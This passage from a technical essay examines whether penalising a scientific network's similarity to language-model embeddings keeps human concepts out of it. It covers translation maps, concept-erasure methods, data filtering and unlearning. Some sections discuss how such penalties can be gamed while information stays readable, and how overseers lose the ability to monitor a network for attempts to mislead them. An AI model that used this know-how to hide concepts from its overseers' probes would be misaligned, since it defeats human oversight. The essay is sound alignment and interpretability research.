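The claim that mappability survives a penalty is therefore strongest for supervised maps and weakest for unsupervised ones. It also depends on the network having been translatable before the penalty. Jha and colleagues conjecture that translation without pairs works between networks with the same objective and kind of data, and a chemistry network shares neither with a language model. Their results for CLIP suggest that even a moderate difference in training makes translation much harder. If mini-vec2vec fails on the penalised melting-point network, it might therefore fail on the unpenalised one too.

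A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. A researcher could start with two of the text models that Dar translated almost perfectly and train one further with a CKA penalty against the other, while preserving its ability to find relevant texts. The researcher would then try translating with a regression and with mini-vec2vec, each with and without whitening. If the regression stays accurate and mini-vec2vec fails only without whitening, the penalty has mostly stretched the space. If both methods fail, the penalty has done more than stretch it. The experiment starts from a case where translation is known to work, though it would not show how a chemistry model behaves.

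### Why a powerful enough map proves little

Arguably, no network is safe from translation, since a sufficiently flexible map can connect almost anything to anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves a version of this for interpretability research. Researchers often claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm if some map connects its hidden states to the algorithm's variables. To test the map, they replace part of a hidden state with its value for another input and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves the task passes this test for any algorithm. Their assumptions are fairly mild. The main one is that each layer gives different inputs different vectors.

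They also tested language models on naming the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Linear maps came close to 100% only in a fully trained model. In one model, the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on. The complexity required was therefore informative, even though the best achievable score was not.

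The theorem concerns maps from networks to algorithms, but a simple argument gives a similar result for maps between networks. If every molecule has its own vector, a powerful enough map could identify the molecule from the vector, look up its name, write a description and compute the language model's embedding of that description. This translation would be perfect even for a network with random weights, because the map would contain all the knowledge about people. With no limit on the map, the designer could prevent translation only by making the network discard the information that identifies the molecule.

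Mappability is still useful despite this objection. Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. Limiting the number of pairs and testing the map on new molecules rules out most maps that merely memorise. These checks do not settle how complex a map should be, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide. The designer can instead report results for several classes of map, and compare each result with that from a random network of the same architecture. If a map reads human concepts from the trained network no better than from the random one, training has not made those concepts easier to read.

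### What the overseer loses

The overseers who inspect the network's reasoning under the STEM AI plan need the same maps. If a penalty raises the number of pairs needed for a translation from 2,000 to 200,000, the overseers also have to find 200,000 pairs. If it raises the number only to 2,100, they lose little, but the designer also gains little.

A penalty would avoid this trade-off only if it affected human concepts and left scientific ones readable. A penalty on similarity to a whole language-model embedding doesn't do this, because the embedding also contains chemistry. It could make "this compound is explosive" as hard to read as "people enjoy this compound". A penalty on probes for chosen human concepts is more selective, but it may also damage scientific features correlated with those concepts.

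As the network's developer, the overseer can usually collect more pairs than an outsider and can keep an unpenalised copy of the network for comparison. The penalty might then block translation without pairs while the overseer's regression still works. That would help against someone who steals a database of vectors, but the designer's main concern is a network that contains a human model, and the regression would show that the information is still there.

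Monitoring also becomes harder during training. A map fitted in the first week may stop working in the second because the network's representation has changed, even though its function has not. The overseer can refit a map for melting point or toxicity using laboratory measurements as labels. Refitting a map that detects whether the network is representing an attempt to mislead its overseers is much harder, because nobody has a trusted set of labelled examples. The overseer might hope to use a language model's understanding of such concepts through a translation, but the penalty is designed to make that difficult.

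### A test for a penalised network

A useful test would fit the same maps to four sets of vectors, with the same molecules and descriptions each time.

| Vectors given to the map | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The penalised network | Shows what is still readable |
| The same network trained with λ = 0 | Shows what the penalty changed |
| The same architecture with random weights | Shows how much the map can do without training |
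| The molecular structure itself | Shows what a translator could do without the network |

The designer should freeze each network, then fit new probes and maps. The maps should include a linear regression on whitened activations and small nonlinear networks of several sizes. The test molecules should come from chemical families missing from the fitting data. Otherwise a map could do well just because the test molecules closely resemble those it was fitted on.

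Each map needs to be trained on several amounts of paired data, such as 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs. Suppose that, with 1,000 pairs, a linear map from the unpenalised network finds the right description for 60% of new molecules. If the penalised network needs 1,200 pairs for the same result, the penalty has had little effect on translation. If it needs 50,000, the penalty has made translation much harder. If its accuracy never exceeds the random network's at any amount of data, the penalty has worked against this class of maps, though perhaps not against others.

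The designer should repeat this at every layer, including those without a penalty, because in Wald and colleagues' experiments similarity rose again after the penalised layer. Fitting maps to several layers at once is also worthwhile, in case a concept is split between them. The unsupervised test should use many random starting points and report how many runs succeed. A single failure is not very informative, because the method often fails on ordinary networks too.

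Stitching experiments need a control in which a network is stitched to itself. Brown and colleagues did this with small language models. The joining layer could in principle learn to change nothing, so any loss of performance comes from the difficulty of training the layer rather than from a difference between networks. A designer could stitch the penalised network to itself before concluding that it is incompatible with a language model. Starting the layer from the least-squares solution also helps, because random starts sometimes got stuck in the experiments on image classifiers.

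The designer should keep at least one class of maps and one set of human concepts out of all decisions about training. If the designer uses test results to choose λ or the penalised layer, they are selecting networks for passing the test, so a good result is weaker evidence that other translations would fail.

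## Removing the information instead of lowering a score

Training can game a similarity penalty because the penalty measures only one way of extracting information from the representation, so the information can remain available to other methods. To avoid this, a penalty would have to limit how well any probe in a stated class can predict the concept, and rescaling or rotating the features must not change that limit. Erasure methods aim for this by changing the representation so that it provably doesn't help those probes predict the concept. The guarantee holds for linear probes, but nobody has a comparable one for nonlinear probes on real networks. If the concept is related to the task, removing it completely can also destroy much of the information the task needs.

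### Linear erasure

Write h for the representation and z for the concept, for example whether people consume a substance for pleasure. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and others proposed in 2020, begins by training a linear classifier to predict z from h. If w is the vector of the classifier's weights, INLP replaces h with

$$h-\frac{w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

which deletes the direction that the classifier used. It then trains a new classifier on the result, deletes that direction too, and continues until no linear classifier does better than chance.

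Spectral attribute removal (SAL) needs no classifier. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) compute the covariance between each neuron and the concept, use it to find the directions of h that vary most with the concept, and delete them. They tested SAL on vectors for 15,000 English words, half associated with men and half with women. Before any deletion, a linear classifier could tell the two halves apart perfectly. Deleting one direction made no difference, but deleting two reduced its accuracy to 50.2%. The vectors still matched people's judgements of which words are similar in meaning afterwards.

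The exact condition that such methods have to meet comes from *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues. They prove that linear probes gain nothing about z if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the concept:

$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid z=1]=\mathbb{E}[h\mid z=0]$$

"Gain nothing" means that no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than a constant answer, for any loss that is convex (curves upwards) in the probe's output. This holds if the two averages are equal, for the reason given for XOR in the section on probes.

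An invertible linear map keeps equal averages equal and different averages different, so it cannot change whether this condition holds. Stretching a feature a hundredfold is such a map, so although it cut CKA to 0.10, it cannot make different averages equal.

Many changes to h would make the averages equal. The method that Belrose and colleagues call LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks the linear one that moves the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept it is

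$$r(h)=h-c\,\frac{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}$$

where μ is the average of h, Σ is its covariance matrix, and c lists the covariance of each neuron with z. The vector c points from one group's average towards the other's, and the fraction is a rescaled linear prediction of z.

A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a representation of substances has two normally distributed features, and people enjoy half of the substances. Feature 1 averages +1 for the substances people enjoy and −1 for the rest, while feature 2 averages 0 in both groups. Each feature has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1.

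- SAL sets feature 1 to zero and keeps feature 2.
- LEACE keeps feature 2 and replaces feature 1 with half of feature 2, which is the best linear guess at feature 1 from what remains. The average squared change is 1.5, compared with 2 for SAL, so later layers that expect the old feature get something closer to it.
- INLP deletes everything. Its first classifier weighs feature 1 twice as heavily as feature 2 and with the opposite sign, because feature 2 helps to cancel noise. Deleting that direction leaves one in which the group averages still differ, so INLP has to delete that one as well.

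In a layer with 512 neurons, an extra deleted direction matters much less.

### Why the guarantee stops at linear probes

The averages are equal only on the data the designer used to fit the eraser. On new inputs they differ slightly, so a linear probe may do a little better than chance. A nonlinear probe may do much better, since two groups with the same average can differ in every other way. The XOR example meets LEACE's condition exactly, but a nonlinear probe can still recover the concept without error.

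*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on photographs of faces. They took vectors from four vision models, used LEACE to erase an attribute such as high cheekbones, and trained probes to recover it. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE and about 0.54 to 0.55 on new faces. A small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90 on new faces.

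Belrose and colleagues argue that linear erasure may still be enough for deep networks, because interpretability research suggests that networks encode features in linear subspaces. They also propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn so that later layers cannot restore what earlier ones lost. Their argument is reasonable for a network that was trained normally and then edited, but much weaker if the eraser is in place during training, because training then favors encoding any useful concept nonlinearly.

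One extension is to apply linear erasure to nonlinear features of the input. A kernel, such as the RBF kernel used earlier with CKA, implicitly gives each input many such features, and erasing linearly among them blocks some nonlinear probes. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, did this for gender in word vectors. They removed one direction in the kernel's feature space, then trained a network to produce ordinary word vectors with the same change.

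Before erasure, classifiers recovered gender more than 99% of the time with every kernel. Afterwards, a classifier that used the same kernel as the eraser was right between 49% and 75% of the time, depending on the kernel. However, the protection hardly transferred to other classifiers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial classifier with the same settings was right 59% of the time, but one with different settings was right 98% of the time. A neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender 97% of the time no matter which kernel the eraser had used, and combining several kernels didn't help.

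A variation on XOR shows how a kernel can miss a concept that a network still encodes. Let the concept be a bit z, and suppose the network stores two random bits, a and b, and a third bit that is 1 when a + b + z is odd. A kernel that contains every feature and every product of two features cannot detect z, because each of these has the same average for both values of z. A kernel that also includes products of three features recovers z exactly, but adding another random bit to the sum would hide z from that kernel too. Any fixed kernel of this type therefore misses some encodings, though real networks may not use them.

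### Nonlinear erasure since 2025

Newer methods try to remove every form of dependence on the concept. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of encoders on vectors from language models. Each encoder produces new vectors, reducing their HSIC (the dependence measure that ReBias used as a penalty) with the concept while keeping it high with the information worth preserving. Between encoders, another step selects features that are useful for the task and unrelated to the concept.

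They tested the results with several nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy. On three datasets, where the concept was gender or race, Obliviator reduced that accuracy to about chance. The best earlier method left it 8 to 14 percentage points higher.

This protection can substantially reduce accuracy on the task the vectors are used for. One of the datasets contains short biographies, and the task is to name the person's profession from 28 options. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports that Obliviator reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from BERT vectors to about 56%, roughly chance. Profession accuracy was then about 61% if Obliviator had used the profession labels and 56% if it had not. In the separate experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, unaltered BERT vectors gave a profession accuracy of 76.9%.

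Simai and colleagues' own method kept profession accuracy at about 74% with the same gender accuracy. It trains an encoder e, which produces the erased vector, together with a decoder d, which reconstructs the original vector x from the erased vector and the concept label:

$$\|x-d(e(x),z)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x),z)$$

The decoder receives z separately, so the encoder can leave z out without making the reconstruction worse. On vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger language model, the method kept 76% profession accuracy with gender accuracy at about 57%, while Obliviator kept roughly 50% to 70%.

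Simai and colleagues also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the erased vector is independent of the concept, the erased vector keeps everything else about the input. This offers limited reassurance because the proof assumes the vector's independence from the concept, which is what a designer would most want to establish. It also assumes that the concept is independent of all other information in the input. Simai and colleagues say that training on a finite sample may not reach these conditions.

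*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open and adds the objection that some earlier methods learn invertible functions, which training makes only nearly non-invertible. An invertible function keeps all the information in its input, so some probe can always recover the concept, even if the tested probes do badly.

Obliviator also poses a practical difficulty because, as *MANCE* (2026) points out, its output may have a different number of dimensions from its input. A designer who erased a concept at the sixth layer of the melting-point network might have to retrain every later layer. These experiments all edited finished vectors from language models. None of them erased a human concept from a scientific model or trained the original network to get around the eraser.

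### The price of full independence

If h is completely independent of z, no probe of any kind can learn about z from h, and no change to the features can get around that. The cost depends on how closely the task label y is related to z. Let I(h; y) be the mutual information, the number of bits that h reveals about y, and let H(y | z) be the uncertainty about y that remains for someone who knows z. Then

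$$I(h;y)\le I(h;y,z)=I(h;z)+I(h;y\mid z)=I(h;y\mid z)\le H(y\mid z)$$

The first step holds because h contains at least as much information about y and z together as about y alone. The next step splits that information into what h contains about z and what it adds about y once z is known. The first part is zero because h and z are independent, and the second can't exceed the uncertainty about y that remains once z is known.

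Suppose y and z are both yes-or-no labels, each equally likely to be yes or no, and they agree 90% of the time. Without z, y has 1 bit of uncertainty. With z, it has

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47$$

h can carry at most 0.47 bits of information about the 1-bit task label, even if the network is otherwise perfect.

The true limit in this example is even lower. Since h is independent of z, any prediction made from h must be yes for the same share q of inputs in both groups. The right answer is yes for 90% of the inputs with z = 1 and 10% of those with z = 0, so the prediction is wrong for at least 0.9 − q of the first group and q − 0.1 of the second. These average to 0.4, so no prediction from h can be right more than 60% of the time. For a balanced yes-or-no label, the information in bits is at most 2a − 1, where a is the best possible accuracy, so h can reveal no more than 0.2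 bits about y.

The rest of the 0.47 bits is useful only to someone who already knows z. For example, h could record whether y and z differ. This h is independent of z and reveals nothing about y by itself, but anyone who also has z can work out y exactly.

The same calculation gives the price for other levels of agreement:

| How often y and z agree | Bound H(y given z), in bits | Most that h can reveal about y, in bits | Best possible accuracy |
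|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 51% |

These are limits on any method, so a better eraser or a larger network would not raise them.

### When the task depends on facts about people

Removing the human concept should reduce accuracy only slightly for a network that predicts melting points. If "solid at room temperature" agreed with "consumed for pleasure" 55% of the time, the network could in principle discard the human concept and still be right 95% of the time. But for a network that predicts whether a new drug is addictive, "addictive" and "consumed for pleasure" might agree 90% of the time. Making that network fully independent of the human concept would leave it almost useless, so the designer would have to give up the task or stop excluding the concept.

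The designer can sometimes avoid this choice by excluding a narrower concept. Predicting addiction requires facts about how molecules act on the human brain, but it probably doesn't require a model of whether an engineer would approve of a report. If the designer is concerned about deception or approval, excluding only those concepts should harm useful predictions much less than excluding everything about people.

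The relation between y and z also depends on which examples the designer collects. Akbari and colleagues changed a set of tweets so that one racial group wrote 80% of the happy ones and 20% of the sad ones, and erasing race then reduced sentiment accuracy more than it did with balanced data. A chemistry dataset made up mostly of medicines could create a similar link between human use and properties that have nothing to do with people. More balanced data would weaken the link, as long as the network isn't later used on molecules for which the link is real.

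Another option is to accept whatever the task label reveals about the concept. He and colleagues tried this on hospital X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which treats that condition. They used the same ranking score as for the faces. Ordinary LEACE lowered a linear probe's score on the diagnosis from 0.91 to 0.73, but among patients with the same diagnosis, probes could still detect the tube with a score of 0.77. A version that equalises the averages separately for each diagnosis kept the task score at 0.87 and left the tube equally detectable. Ordinary LEACE therefore reduced task performance more without hiding the tube any better within a diagnosis, though it did weaken the overall link between the vectors and the tube. He and colleagues prove that if the task and the concept are related, no representation can meet both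 linear conditions and keep a linear signal for the task.

Full independence is also stricter than the designer's goal. Whether people enjoy caffeine is a fixed fact about caffeine, so any representation that identifies the molecule also determines z. Even the raw molecular structure fails an independence test, although it contains no model of any person. To pass, the network would have to produce the same distribution of vectors for substances people enjoy as for those they don't.

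Erasing a single concept may remove surprisingly little information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves a bound like the one above for the whole input x instead of a task label: under perfect erasure, h can keep at most H(x | z) bits about x. With 10,000 equally likely molecules, half of them enjoyed, identifying one takes 13.3 bits, and 12.3 of those can remain. The network could reach this limit by pairing each enjoyed molecule with an unenjoyed one and giving both the same vector. If the two have the same melting point, this does not reduce accuracy on the task. But the losses add up, and erasing ten unrelated concepts of this kind would leave only 3.3 bits, about enough to sort the molecules into ten groups.

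### Leaving the data out of training

A designer can keep information out of a network from the start instead of removing it later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, argues that filtering a language model's pretraining data builds in safeguards that resist tampering. This resistance matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can train them further to bring back what the developers left out.

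Filtering is probably more robust than a penalty, because a penalised network may keep the concept in a form that its probes miss. Later training then only has to make the concept readable again. This fits Song and Shmatikov's finding that retrained networks usually beat networks trained from scratch at predicting a sensitive attribute. A network never trained on the concept would have to learn more of the relevant features from new examples. A direct test would compare how much new data a filtered network and a penalised network each need to learn the concept, with an untrained network as the baseline.

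Filtering the training data gives only partial resistance to tampering, since a capable network can learn a missing subject from enough new text. Filters also make mistakes, because the same facts can appear in very different forms. The appendix of *Deep Ignorance* includes prompts for rewriting a scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam, and a filter that only recognised journal articles would miss both.

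Filtering also does not control what the model is given later. A language model that has never read about a subject may still be able to use a document about it that a user or a search tool supplies. The melting-point network largely avoids this problem because it accepts only molecules, but someone could give a chapter on psychology to a STEM AI that reads technical papers.

Filtering the proposed system's training data avoids the strange requirement of independence. A network trained only on molecules and melting points can tell caffeine from table salt without having learned that people like caffeine. Its representation might still help someone predict enjoyment, but whoever fits the probe would have to supply the facts about people.

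### Unlearning, with CKA as the evidence

If a network has already been trained on the data, a developer can try to make it forget them. This is called machine unlearning, and it is usually considered successful if the resulting network is like one retrained from scratch without those data. Many methods change only the final classifier, so a probe on an earlier layer can still detect the forgotten class. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses CKA to measure forgetting in the representation.

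Their score combines forgetting with retention. Let A be the CKA between the edited network and the original on the images it should forget, and let B be the same quantity on the images it should remember. The score is

$$\frac{2(1-A)B}{(1-A)+B}$$

and it approaches 1 when the representation changes completely for the forgotten images and stays the same for the others. When a retrained network is available, they use it for comparison instead of the original. The edited network should then have a high CKA with it on both sets of images.

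Low CKA with the original network is weak evidence of forgetting, because training can lower CKA without removing any information. Suppose some feature varies among the forgotten images but is nearly constant among the rest. Stretching that feature could reduce A to 0.10 and leave B at 0.95, which gives a high score of 0.92, even though a linear probe could still read everything it read before. A low A does show that the representation has changed, so it can rule out methods that edit only the classifier.

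A high CKA with a retrained network is better evidence, since it is harder to get by accident. But traces of the forgotten class could survive in low-variance directions, which barely affect CKA. The retrained network may not be free of the concept either, because networks readily learn attributes they were not trained to predict. It would help to know how similar the original network already was to the retrained one, since that is the baseline for any improvement.

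Le and colleagues' method also shows the difference between linear and complete erasure. In the idealised geometry behind it, a trained classifier places the images of each class at one corner of a regular simplex, such as a tetrahedron for four classes. To forget a class, the method deletes the direction pointing to its corner, which moves the forgotten images to the centre. With four classes, the other three then form a triangle around the centre, each about 0.94 from it if the original corners were at distance 1.

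If the classes are equally common, the centre is also the average of the three remaining classes. The forgotten class and the rest therefore have the same average vector, so by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, no linear probe can extract any information about which images belong to the forgotten class. But a probe that measures the length of each vector would identify all of them, because they are the only images at the centre. Real features are more scattered, so this probe would make some errors. A designer should still run such a probe before concluding from CKA that a network has forgotten anything.
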